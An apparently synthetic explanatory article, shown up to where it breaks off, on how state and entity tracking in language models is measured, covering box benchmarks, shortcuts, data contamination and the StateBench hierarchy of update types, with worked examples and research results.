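# Entity and variable state tracking in language models: how it is measured and whether code-style input improves it

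## What it means for a language model to track state

State tracking is the ability to work out the current condition of things as a text or a program changes them step by step. Examples include tracking the contents of a box that people keep rearranging and the value of a program variable that changes every few lines. A language model (a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next) needs this ability whenever an answer depends on a whole sequence of events and isn't stated in any single sentence. Researchers usually call it entity tracking when the events are described in ordinary prose. They study how to measure state tracking so that a high score reflects the ability, and whether models do better when the problem is written as code.

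### A worked example

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced a test about boxes, and their smallest illustration of it is enough to fix the vocabulary. At the start Box 1 holds a book, Box 2 an apple and Box 4 a brain. Then the book goes into Box 2, a bell goes into Box 4, and finally the bell and the brain both go into Box 5. What does Box 2 hold now? The apple and the book. Anyone can reach that answer by writing down the contents of every box after each step:

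| Point in the text | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | book | apple | brain | empty |
| After the book moves to Box 2 | empty | apple, book | brain | empty |
| After the bell goes into Box 4 | empty | apple, book | brain, bell | empty |
| After bell and brain move to Box 5 | empty | apple, book | empty | bell, brain |

Each box is an *entity*, something a text refers to whose condition can change. People and program variables can also be entities. The *state* of an entity is its condition at a given point, so every cell of the table gives one state. An *operation* is one step that changes a state.

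Most operations in a long text have nothing to do with the entity in the question. Only the first operation touches Box 2, so Box 2 has one *relevant operation*. Box 4 has two, since the bell goes in and then everything comes out. If the text had also opened with a pin in Box 6 and never mentioned that box again, Box 6 would have none, and a model could answer a question about it by copying the opening sentence. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports accuracy separately for each number of relevant operations, because a single average would mix questions that can be answered by copying with those that require following a change.

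The same problem makes a short Python program:

```python
box1 = {"book"}
box2 = {"apple"}
box4 = {"brain"}
box5 = set()

box1.remove("book")
box2.add("book")

box4.add("bell")

box4.remove("bell")
box4.remove("brain")
box5.add("bell")
box5.add("brain")

print(box2)
```

Python prints the apple and the book, in either order because sets are unordered. The program poses the same problem as the English version in a different *surface format*, meaning the wording or notation that presents the problem, but it also gives more information. The English sentence about the book gives only its destination, so the reader has to recall that the book was in Box 1. The program has a line that removes the book from Box 1, so whoever wrote that line had already done a small part of the tracking. A more literal translation would define a function that searches all the boxes for the book before moving it.

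### Binding is the easier half

Even before anything moves in the example, a model has to link the apple to Box 2 and the brain to Box 4. Linking an entity to a stated property, when nothing changes afterwards, is called *binding*. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies binding with texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model must link Bob to Thailand rather than France. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that when a text lists many such pairs, the cue that models take from a pair's position in the list becomes unreliable for pairs in the middle, and models have to compensate with other cues.

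Binding alone gives the wrong answer to the box problem once the book moves. The opening sentences pair the book with Box 1, which is now empty, and only the apple with Box 2, which now holds both objects. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, treat binding as a prerequisite of tracking and ask what a model does beyond it. Putting an object into a box creates a new link much like those in the opening description. Removing an object requires undoing a link, even though the sentence that created it is still in the text. Moving an object requires undoing its link to one box and creating a link to another.

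A model can answer correctly without doing any of this. For example, it could list every object that shares a clause with the name of the box. This rule correctly gives the apple and the book for Box 2, but it gives the brain and the bell for Box 4, which is empty. A rule that yields correct answers without following the operations is called a *shortcut*. The question about Box 2 is therefore a poor test of tracking, and the question about Box 4 is a better one.

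### How a transformer reads the problem

Most large language models are transformers, which process text differently from the way the table does. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw information from any token before it. When the question about Box 2 arrives at the end, the model can still draw on all the earlier sentences, so it doesn't need to have kept a record.

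An older design, the recurrent neural network, has to keep one. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write its working as

s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)),

where x(t) is the input at step t, s(t) is the network's internal summary after that step, and f is the update that it applies each time. If s(0) is the top row of the table and x(1) is the sentence about the book, then s(1) is the second row. A recurrent network carries the row forward and discards the sentence. A transformer keeps the sentences and often postpones the choice of what matters until the question comes.

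A transformer could compute the state after each operation in turn, but only for a limited number of operations. Information flows only upwards through its layers, so each new state would have to sit in a higher layer than the one before it. A method that needs fewer steps combines neighbouring pairs of operations, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Eight operations take three rounds this way, and a thousand take ten. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found that models trained on sequences that reshuffle a set of objects used versions of this method. Tang and colleagues found that models solving English box problems instead gather all the information about the queried box at once, when the question names it.

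Saying that a language model tracks state can mean either that it gives the correct current state or that it maintains a state as it reads the text. Mozer and colleagues insist on this difference, and regard looking things up as conceptually distinct from keeping a state up to date. Most benchmarks use the behavioural sense, in which a model tracks state if it gives the correct current state after a sequence of operations, however it does so, provided that the test rules out shortcuts. A benchmark can hardly do more with answers alone because, as Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *WMIP*, a final answer cannot show whether the model maintained the state or recomputed it at the end.

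Kim and Schuster defend the behavioural sense by comparing models with people who may reread the description, since a transformer can always look back at the text. They report no trouble doing the task themselves this way, though hardly anyone could recite the result after hearing the contents of seven boxes and a dozen operations once. Their defence seems right for scoring, but how a model reaches its answers still matters because different methods fail on different inputs. The models that Tang and colleagues examined marked an object as gone from every box when it was removed from one. From this, the researchers predicted wrong answers that earlier tests had missed, and then observed them.

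The task also changes considerably if the model may write before it answers. *Written steps*, also known as chain of thought, are intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. For the box problem, they might be the table above, one row per line. Each row becomes part of the input for what follows, so the model has to apply only one operation at a time and the limit on layers matters less. Hou and colleagues gave 18 models the same problems, each with three to seven gains, losses or transfers of points, under two conditions. When the prompt demanded a bare number and left almost no room for other text, the models got 31.7% right. When they had room to write and were told to work step by step, they got 88.0% right. Neither figure is the "true" ability, so a claim about how well a model tracks state means little without knowing which condition produced it.

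The strongest current models still struggle with some kinds of state tracking. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, tested commercial Gemini, Claude and GPT models on long sequences of changes to variables. The models did well when each line stated a variable's new value outright. They became less accurate with longer sequences when a new value depended on an old one, as in x = x + 5, or when variables took values from one another. On the hardest problems, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

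Failures of this kind also occur outside the laboratory. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation* (Toyooka, Aizawa and Yamakata, 2025) notes that recipes often leave out the state of an ingredient partway through. In an interactive story, a narrator model may let a character walk through a door that it has just described as locked. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models against a deliberately difficult player, and the best model completed twenty turns without a contradiction or broken plot rule in only 42% of runs. Debugging also depends on tracking state. *DebugRepair* (2026) describes a faulty function that correctly raises an input of −0.5 to 0.0 but then computes a colour from the old −0.5, a mistake that becomes obvious to anyone who follows the values. A model that operates software tools over many turns can also issue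 a well-formed command based on stale information. *From State to Action* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to the way such models mix tracking state with deciding what to do next.

### Three things that "using code" can mean

A good deal of evidence suggests that code is related to state tracking in language models, but "code helps" can refer to three quite different practices. The box problem shows how much they differ.

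A *code prompt* restates a problem as program text, which the model reads but does not run. For example, we could give a model the Python program above instead of the English sentences and ask what Box 2 contains. In *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024) had a model translate questions and their background documents into code, with a variable for each key entity, an "if" block for each condition and the original sentences as comments. The same model then answered in plain English from the code. No interpreter ran the code, so any gain had to come from the new notation or from some other effect of the translation.

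Code can also be part of a model's training. A *code-trained model* is one trained on large amounts of program code, whatever format its users choose for their prompts. Kim and colleagues compared pairs such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, which is Llama 2 after further training on some 500 billion tokens of code. They gave both models the box problem in English, with no code in the test, so any advantage for Code Llama had to come from its training. Kim and Schuster had already guessed that code may teach models to keep track of variables more effectively than prose does, because writing correct code requires it.

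State can also be tracked by running a program. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) includes an extreme case that used no language model. A fixed pattern-matching rule picked out the pair that each line of a document swapped, and a small executor carried out the swaps. Together they solved all 15 test documents, taking a median of 0.26 milliseconds for 1,000 events. More commonly, a model writes the program from a prose description and an interpreter runs it. Such a system can be extremely reliable and is probably worth considering for anyone who only needs the right answer. But the interpreter tracks the state, so a perfect score shows that the model translated the problem correctly, which is a useful skill but a different one from tracking state.

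These practices also occur together, which makes results hard to interpret. Puerto and colleagues chose models trained on both prose and code so that a single model could handle both kinds of prompt. This was a sensible way to hold training constant, but it leaves open how a model trained on little code would respond to the same prompts. Isolating the effect of notation requires a *matched pair*, meaning the same problem with the same correct answer, written once in plain text and once as code, and given to the same model without executing anything. The English and Python versions of the box problem would be a matched pair if the Python version didn't reveal where the book was.

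## Building a test that shortcuts cannot pass

The same score on a state-tracking test can come from tracking or from a shortcut, and one experiment shows how easy it is to confuse the two. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for signs that two transformer models, T5 and BART, record the situation that a text describes. One of their data sets, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations, to name what each beaker held after each instruction. The probe used the activations for the opening words about that beaker, which in T5 and BART can also reflect later sentences. It correctly identified the contents of 75.0% of beakers for BART and 75.5% for T5.

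Kim and Schuster separated the Alchemy questions that need tracking from those that don't. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so most questions (62.7%) concerned a beaker that still held its original contents. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had started with liquid was now empty, which can often be read from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". Only the remaining 12.4% clearly required combining the starting contents with later events. The probe got 3.1% of these right, compared with 86.8% of the others, so they added only about 0.4 percentage points to its overall accuracy (0.124 × 3.1).

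Li and colleagues reported several of the warning signs themselves, including that always answering with the original contents scores 62.7% and that a probe on an untrained network scores 64.9%. They put more weight on a stricter score, the share of cases with all seven beakers right. On that score, copying the original contents got zero, while the probe got 7.6% for BART and 14.3% for T5. In their error analysis for BART, every wrong answer was either the beaker's original contents or "empty". The probe was correct for about 55% of the beakers that had changed, but two-thirds of those beakers had ended up empty, so always answering "empty" would have scored higher on them.

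None of this proves that T5 and BART track nothing. A simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a complicated way. When Li and colleagues trained a more powerful probe on BART's activations, it got all seven beakers right in 53.5% of cases, though a probe that powerful may do some of the tracking itself. Kim and Schuster concluded only that the evidence didn't settle the question. They then designed a test that scores a model's answers instead of probing its activations.

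### Four design rules

The new test follows four rules, each of which blocks a shortcut.

The states in the questions shouldn't resemble states that are common in ordinary text. Eggs often end up in a bowl, so a model could answer a question about a recipe from general knowledge. General knowledge doesn't help a model work out which of seven numbered boxes contains a brain.

No single word or phrase should reveal the state without the earlier text. "Drain" breaks this rule in Alchemy because it can reveal that a beaker is empty, and this weakens the evidence from another of Li and colleagues' experiments. They took a model's activations for a beaker that had been drained in one text and inserted them into its activations for a different text. The model then tended to write instructions that treated the beaker as empty. The inserted activations always came from a fully drained beaker, so Kim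 and Schuster argue that the experiment mainly shows the influence of the word "drain". Their own benchmark has no operation that simply empties a box.

The third rule is that any examples the model learns from, whether in the prompt or in further training, should share few words with the test items. Li and colleagues' second data set came from TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games, and some facts were the same in every game, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom. Guessing the most common answer from the training games, without reading the current game, reaches 88.5%, which makes the probe's 96.9% look less impressive.

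A model can also learn a template from examples. If it has seen a problem in which Box 0 holds two objects and every other box holds one, it could answer a new problem with the same layout by reusing the old answer and swapping in the new nouns. Kim and Schuster call this slot-filling, and their fourth rule forbids test items that a model could solve this way. To enforce it, they gave each starting layout a signature that lists the number of objects per box, such as 2111111, and kept layouts with the same signature from appearing in both the training and the test data.

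### The box benchmark

Kim and Schuster's benchmark is a larger version of the box problem from the previous section. It has seven boxes, which hold up to three objects each and start with two on average. The objects are drawn from 100 common English nouns for things that could plausibly fit in a box. A program generates a random starting state and then twelve random operations, choosing only operations that are possible at that point. An operation can put a new object into a box, remove an object or move it to another box, and some operations handle two or more objects at once. The program uses templates to turn each step into an English sentence. It also records what is in each box, so the correct answer is always available.

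Each scenario in the benchmark has one question about each of the seven boxes before any operation and again after each of the twelve operations. That makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario, or 200,200 across the 2,200 scenarios.

In one example, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife. The glass moves to Box 4 and a guitar moves in from Box 2, while three other operations involve only other boxes. Box 6 now contains the guitar and the knife. An answer is correct only if it names exactly these objects, so "the guitar" alone is wrong, and so is "the glass, the guitar and the knife". The scoring ignores differences unrelated to tracking, such as the order of the objects or a missing "the".

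Lucky guesses are rare under exact-set scoring but still possible, so Kim and Schuster compared every model with a random baseline. The baseline names between zero and three objects, chosen at random from those that have shared a clause with the box. For Box 6 the candidates are the glass, the knife and the guitar. If each number of objects is equally likely, the baseline picks the correct pair one time in twelve (1/4 × 1/3). A baseline that chose from all thirteen objects in the text would be right one time in 312, but it would be a weaker test because a model can easily learn which objects appear near the name of a box. A model has to beat the stronger baseline by a clear margin before its score is evidence of tracking.

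Baselines can also expose faults in the scoring. BabyLM, a challenge for models trained on small amounts of text, still used the box task in its official 2026 evaluation, but as multiple choice, with the option the model rates most probable counted as its answer. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) describes models designed to fill in missing words that scored about 42% on the task before any training, far above nominal chance. The length of the answer options and the frequency of their words had influenced the scores. Accuracy was also lowest on questions with no relevant operation and highest on those with five, the reverse of what real tracking would produce. Testing an untrained model takes little effort and would have caught the fault.

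### Three harder variants

The basic benchmark still gives models some help, because its operations name every object and its solved examples use the same wording as its questions. Kim and Schuster wrote three variants that remove some of this help.

AltForms changes the wording between the examples and the test. A solved example in the prompt might read "Take the furby out of Container A", while the test item reads "Remove the car from Box 1". The example and test sentences share no words except "the" and "into". A model that has only learned a surface pattern from the examples should do badly on this test.

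MoveContents adds an operation that doesn't name the objects, such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6". If Box 2 held the tea, the tea is now in Box 6, but no sentence mentions the tea and Box 6 together. Listing the objects that appear near the box's name no longer works, and a random baseline built on shared clauses can't find the tea either. As with "drain", though, anyone can answer that Box 2 is empty right after this sentence without knowing what it held, so questions about the receiving box are more informative.

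In AmbiRef, objects have adjectives that the operations sometimes leave out. For example, Box 0 holds a red guitar and Box 2 a blue one, and the text says "Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6". The correct answer for Box 6 must then include the *blue* guitar, which the reader can identify only by knowing what was in Box 2 at that moment.

### Why one average is not enough

Even a careful benchmark contains many easy questions. Twelve operations can change at most 24 boxes between them, since each affects one or two, so a box sees fewer than four relevant operations on average by the end of a scenario. Many questions concern boxes that haven't changed at all. Kim and colleagues show what an average over all these questions can hide, with results for Llama 7B, an open model, and FLoat, a version of it with extra training on arithmetic:

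| Questions | Llama 7B | FLoat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 28.67% | 27.55% |
| No relevant operation | 97.93% | 89.33% |
| One or more relevant operations | 4.34% | 5.85% |

Llama 7B scored 28.67% mostly by copying the starting description. It answered almost perfectly when no operation was relevant to the question and failed on nearly everything else, so the score overstates its ability to track state. Its overall accuracy and its accuracy on each kind of question imply that about 26% of the questions had no relevant operation. If half the questions had been of this kind, the same model would have scored about 51%.

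The average also misleadingly ranks Llama 7B above FLoat, because Llama 7B is better at copying. FLoat is slightly better on the questions that involve a change, but this means little because neither model beat the random baseline on them.

Counting relevant operations still leaves some easy questions. If a bell goes into a box and comes out again, the box has had two relevant operations but holds its original contents, so a model can answer correctly by repeating the opening description. Kim and Schuster therefore also split the questions by whether the answer differs from the starting state. Questions where it differs test tracking, and the rest show whether a model is just copying.

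Splitting the results this way leaves few questions in some groups, particularly those with six or seven relevant operations. Kim and Schuster reported 95% confidence intervals for each group. For some experiments with paid models, they used a smaller sample, drawn separately for each number of relevant operations so that it still included the longer cases.

### What models did in 2023

Kim and Schuster first tested models that had no special training on boxes. Each prompt contained an instruction, two solved examples and the new problem. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, seemed to ignore the operations and mostly repeated the starting description, so it did well when the state hadn't changed and very badly when it had. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, also mostly repeated the starting state, and did so less accurately as the number of operations grew.

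Only text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, consistently beat the random baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. Its accuracy fell as relevant operations accumulated but was still above 25% after seven. The AltForms wording lowered its accuracy only slightly, and only when a box had more than two relevant operations. On MoveContents and AmbiRef, it beat the baseline on short sequences but quickly fell toward it on longer ones. GPT-4, released during the study, did considerably better on the basic test and both of these variants, though its accuracy also declined with more operations. GPT-3.5 models were trained on much more code than GPT-3, which might explain text-davinci-003's advantage, but this comparison couldn't isolate the effect of code.

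The researchers then trained T5 directly on box problems. On new scenarios in the familiar format, its accuracy was nearly perfect. If that had been the only test, it would have been easy to conclude that T5 had learned to track entities in general. The other tests gave a less flattering picture:

- With object names that T5 hadn't seen in this training, accuracy dropped only slightly.
- After training on at most two operations, T5 was still right in more than 45% of cases with longer sequences.
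- With entirely different wording, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the random baseline.
- With both different wording and longer sequences, T5 did no better than the baseline.

T5 also made mistakes when its training included MoveContents or AmbiRef problems, almost all on questions involving the context-dependent operations. So training had taught it something more general than a list of answers, but much of what it learned depended on the wording. An untrained copy of the network, given the same box problems, mostly answered that boxes were empty, so T5's earlier training on ordinary text mattered too.

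Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, object to the box format itself. They argue that it is closer to a logic puzzle or a program than to ordinary reading, so a model's failure may reflect the format more than poor entity tracking. Their own test uses short stories about people who carry objects between locations, and asks where one object ended up. The 48 people who took the test chose the right location 79.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell as the stories involved more objects and places. Accuracy in the Pythia family, a set of open models of different sizes, rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The models matched people from 410 million parameters upwards, a size far below GPT-3's.

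This corrects the idea that only very large or code-trained models can track anything, but the two tests don't measure quite the same thing. In the stories, models only had to give the correct ending a higher probability than an incorrect one, which is much easier than naming an exact set of objects. The question about a single object may also allow a shortcut, which is to find the last place the text links to that object. Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object they asked about and found that its position made no significant difference in people. That rules out a simple preference for whatever came last, but a reader who looks up the object's latest location would also pass this check.

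### A shortcut that the benchmark missed

Kim and Schuster's rules covered the shortcuts they had thought of, but Tang and colleagues later found that models tend to treat an object removed from one box as gone from all of them. The original benchmark can't detect this because each object exists in only one place, the program never generates an impossible removal, and an object that has left the boxes never comes back. A model that doesn't track which box lost the object can therefore still answer correctly.

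Tang and colleagues wrote three new kinds of question in which it does matter, with 300 items of each kind. The table gives the share of answers that wrongly left out the object:

| Kind of question | Example | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two objects with one name | There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
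| An object that returns | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The wrong-box question is probably the weakest of the three because it contains an impossible instruction, and a model that drops the hat may be treating "Box 0" as a typo. The other two describe ordinary events. The larger model had almost no trouble with the returning peach, but it lost the second pill more than a quarter of the time. A test builder can add both kinds of question by changing the generator slightly to allow duplicate names and let objects come back.

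### When the model has already seen the test

A model can also pass a test by remembering it. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the recall of exact sequences of text, often from the training data, verbatim memorisation. It warns that test items in that data may inflate scores. Kim and Schuster had foreseen this, so they published their data in a password-protected file and asked people not to post the unpacked version.

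The precaution seems not to have worked. In *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a later OpenAI model, the beginnings of some published box problems. The model continued them almost word for word, including the answer. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the program chose the operations at random. To guess even one "put" sentence, a model would have to pick the right noun from about a hundred and the right box from seven.

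It is unclear how much memorisation has raised scores, because La Malfa and colleagues demonstrated it in only one model and didn't measure its effect on accuracy. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results were probably not inflated by memorisation, since Kim and Schuster ran those experiments in January 2023, before their paper came out that July. Newer models may have seen the published items in training, so a high score on them could reflect tracking, memory or both.

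Problems written as code carry the same risk. La Malfa and colleagues asked three models to work out the results of five well-known algorithms, with the function names disguised. The models did well, but their accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers made small changes that altered the output, such as sorting from largest to smallest. At least part of the models' success had come from recognising a famous program. A state-tracking test in code should therefore use programs that nobody has written before.

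The remedy is to generate new items for every evaluation. This takes little work with a benchmark like the box task, since the program that writes the problem also works out the answer. Drożdż and Heilbron did this for their stories, and added versions with made-up words or implausible objects. The models did about as well on these as on the standard stories, which suggests that they weren't relying on familiar associations between things and places. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), a study of how models look up facts in long documents, built its names from invented syllables and scored only facts that a model would be very unlikely to guess. Its generator started from a fixed random seed, a number that makes the program produce the same "random" items every time, so that the test is reproducible. Anyone with the generator and the seed can recreate the test, so it makes sense to keep the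 seed private until the evaluation is over.

A test needs new scenarios, not just new names. If only the nouns change, a model that remembers the old problem can reuse its answer with the new names. Invented names can also make a problem harder for reasons unrelated to tracking, for example because the model has to copy an unfamiliar string of letters. Questions whose answers no operation changes can check for this. If accuracy drops on those too, the names themselves are making the problem harder.

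### A checklist

For anyone building a state-tracking test, or judging a score on one:

- Generate new scenarios for each evaluation, with names that don't suggest an answer, and keep the seed private.
- Search the operations for words that reveal the final state on their own, such as "drain" or "empty".
- Use different wording and different layouts in any examples that the model learns from.
- Include operations that make sense only if the reader knows the current state.
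- Include duplicate names and objects that leave and come back.
- Require the complete state, with nothing missing and nothing extra.
- Run the simple rules through the same scoring: repeat the starting state, guess from nearby objects, and test an untrained model if one is available.
- Report accuracy for each number of relevant operations, with confidence intervals, and separate the answers that differ from the starting state.

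## Choosing which kinds of change to test

Two problems with the same number of relevant operations can differ greatly in difficulty. If a program sets x to 4, then to 7, then to 2, the last operation alone determines the final value of x. If it sets x to 4, then adds 5, then adds 2, the final value depends on all three operations. A test designer therefore has to choose the kinds of change as well as their number.

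*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty et al., November 2026) introduces StateBench, a benchmark that is the most systematic guide to choosing which kinds of change to test. It sorts changes to variables into four levels and generates comparable problems at each one.

### Four kinds of update

Each row below has a short program of one kind and asks for the final value of x.

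| Kind of update | Program | Final x | Lines the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` / `let y = 7` / `let z = 1` | 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Overwrite with a new value | `x = 4` / `y = 7` / `x = 2` / `y = 9` | 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Update from the variable's own value | `x = 4` / `x = x + 5` / `y = 3` / `x = x + 2` | 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Copy or swap between variables | `x = 4` / `y = 7` / `z = 1` / `y, z = z, y` / `x, y = y, x` | 1 | 3 of 5 |

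In the write-once program, any line that sets x gives the answer, however far back it is. With overwriting, the reader has to find the most recent line that sets x, because `x = 4` is still in the text but is now wrong. With self-updates, the reader has to go back to the last plain assignment, `x = 4`, and include every addition since. The order of the additions doesn't matter, so a running total is enough.

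Swaps are harder to follow. The last line of the fourth program gives x the value of y, so the reader has to find out what y held at that moment. That value came from z, which started as 1. Two of the three lines needed to find the answer don't mention x. The order of the swaps also matters, since reversing them would make the answer 7.

Petty and colleagues made the four levels comparable by deriving them from the same problem. Their program first generates a problem that mixes overwrites with swaps, writing each swap as three copies through a temporary variable. For the self-update version, it replaces each copy with an addition that produces the same value, wrapping around at a maximum like the hours on a clock. For the overwrite version, it replaces each copy with the value itself, and for the write-once version, it makes every assignment repeat the variable's starting value. All four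 versions have the same number of variables and the same positions for the assignments, so a difference in accuracy comes from the kind of update.

By this scheme, the basic box benchmark mostly tests overwriting. The operations that Tang and colleagues label PUT, REMOVE and MOVE each name an object and replace its old location with a new one. The latest sentence about an apple is enough to locate it, but answering a question about a box requires checking every object this way. "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6" is different, because an object's new location depends on its old one. This may partly explain why models fell towards the baseline so quickly on the MoveContents variant.

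### The algebra behind the levels

The four levels come from a branch of algebra that studies monoids. A monoid is a set of updates in which doing one update after another always has the same effect as a single update in the set. The set also includes "do nothing". For example, "add 5" followed by "add 2" has the same effect as "add 7", while "add 5" followed by "set to 2" has the same effect as "set to 2". Each StateBench problem is a long chain of updates, and solving it means working out their combined effect.

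In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that simple parts are enough to build every finite monoid. The parts form a cascade, in which each one can react to the condition of the parts before it. One part is the flip-flop, a memory cell with the updates "set to a", "set to b" and "leave alone". The others are groups, which are sets of reversible updates. Petty and colleagues define their levels by the parts that each one needs:

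- Write-once problems need only a switch that turns on once and never turns off.
- Overwriting needs flip-flops. Petty and colleagues call this level aperiodic, because repeating an update such as `x = 2` never leads back to an earlier state.
- Self-updates also need counters that wrap around, like a clock. The mathematical name for this level is soluble.
- Swaps among many variables can require groups that no combination of counters can imitate.

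The third and fourth levels are harder because they include reversible changes, such as adding 5 on a clock face or swapping two variables. These changes don't erase any information, so every earlier step still counts. "Set to 2" overwrites a variable's old value, so earlier steps no longer matter for that variable.

A test aimed at the hardest level should use at least five variables. Counters can reproduce any rearrangement of up to four objects, and the hardest kind of group first appears with five, so theorists like to test models on rearrangements of five objects. StateBench includes problems with two and four variables, whose swaps belong in this strict sense to the self-update level. Rearrangement is also a good stand-in for other tasks. Li, Guo and Andreas point out that following a machine with a fixed number of states, or evaluating a logical expression, can be reduced to it.

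A simpler measure, *sensitivity*, captures much of the difference between the levels. It is the share of steps at which changing a value could alter the final answer. In an overwrite problem with four variables and 49 assignments, at most four assignments set the final values, so sensitivity is about 0.08. Petty and colleagues report a median of about 0.08 for both write-once and overwrite problems, 0.76 for self-updates and 0.75 for swaps.

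Sensitivity varies widely around the medians. Some swap problems have a sensitivity of only 0.04, presumably because an overwrite near the end wiped out most of what came before. A test could therefore contain hundreds of swaps and still be easy, so it makes sense to report the sensitivity of each problem. Among models that had learned swap problems of ordinary length, accuracy was lower on the more sensitive ones. However, sensitivity can't separate self-updates from swaps, since their medians are almost equal. They differ because a model can add up increments in any order but has to apply swaps in sequence.

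### What is possible at any length

Theorists ask whether a type of model could solve a kind of problem for inputs of any length. Even overwriting a variable is awkward for transformers, because attention has to find the current value of x by picking the latest of many lines that set x. In one construction, which Petty and colleagues use in a proof, every matching line gets the same score plus a small bonus that grows with its position. In a longer text, more bonuses have to fit into the same range, so the model needs more precise numbers to tell them apart.

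An idealised transformer that has that growing precision and attends only to the best match can solve write-once, overwrite and self-update problems of any length. It can't solve swaps in general if a widely believed but unproved conjecture about computational complexity holds.

Real transformers have limited precision, and training may not find a solution that a transformer can represent. Earlier experiments had suggested that C-RASP is the class of tasks that transformers can learn from short sequences and then carry out on longer ones. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which tasks with a fixed number of states belong to this class. All write-once tasks do, but the flip-flop doesn't. Yang and colleagues then trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to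 150. Membership in C-RASP predicted success better than earlier classifications had.

Recurrent models have an advantage because they can overwrite their memory directly. Petty and colleagues studied a recent design, Gated DeltaNet, or GDN. Leaving out one scaling factor, its memory changes with each token as follows:

S(t) = (I − β k kᵀ) S(t−1) + β k vᵀ

Here S is the table of numbers used as memory, k is an address in it, v is the new content, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the update. With β = 0, the memory stays the same. With β = 1, the first term erases whatever is stored at k and the second writes v there, so the update overwrites the old content in one step. With β = 2 and v = 0, the update is a reflection, and applying it twice restores the original memory. If k is (1, −1)/√2 across two rows of S, the reflection swaps those rows.

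A GDN that allows β up to 2 can therefore solve all four kinds of problem in principle. A GDN limited to β up to 1 can solve all write-once and overwrite problems, and Petty and colleagues were surprised to prove that it can also solve some clock-type problems. In their example, the GDN distinguishes odd from even because rounding errors move its memory back and forth between two values.

All the limits on transformers apply to models that answer without writing out intermediate steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys proofs that a transformer with unlimited written steps can simulate any computer program by recording the state in the text it generates. Experiments are needed to show whether a model does this without errors over thousands of steps.

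### Training small models on each level

Petty and colleagues tested the theory on six designs: two transformers, two GDNs and two hybrids that combine transformer and GDN layers. They trained each 275-million-parameter model from random weights on StateBench problems with 8 to 256 assignments, then tested it on problems with up to 64,000 assignments, 250 times as many as in the longest training example.

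Both transformers learned write-once and overwrite problems well at their training lengths. One had no explicit information about token positions, and its accuracy fell as soon as problems exceeded those lengths. The other, which used a common method of encoding position, stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. Neither fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths.

The GDNs solved write-once, overwrite and self-update problems perfectly up to 64,000 assignments. They learned swaps perfectly at the training lengths but failed on longer problems. The version with β up to 2 did not fail until roughly ten times the training length, while the restricted version failed as soon as problems exceeded the training length. The hybrids behaved much like the GDNs inside them.

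This mostly matches the theory, with two exceptions. Transformers should be able to solve write-once problems of any length, but both eventually failed. The unrestricted GDN could in principle solve swaps of any length, but training on short examples didn't produce that solution. The restricted GDN's perfect record on self-updates fits the odd result about rounding, though the proof doesn't cover every self-update problem. The theory is therefore a better guide to which level a model will fail on than to the length at which it will start failing.

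*Learning State-Tracking from Code* describes similar experiments that trained models on rearrangements written as interactive Python sessions, in which print statements occasionally revealed the variables. Suitable recurrent models did very well, but transformers still failed despite the code format.

### What general-purpose models can do

A model trained only on StateBench shows what its design can learn, but users usually want to know about models trained on ordinary text. Petty and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 (an open transformer with 7 billion parameters), its hybrid version, and several smaller models trained on the same data. These models chose among five possible final states, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

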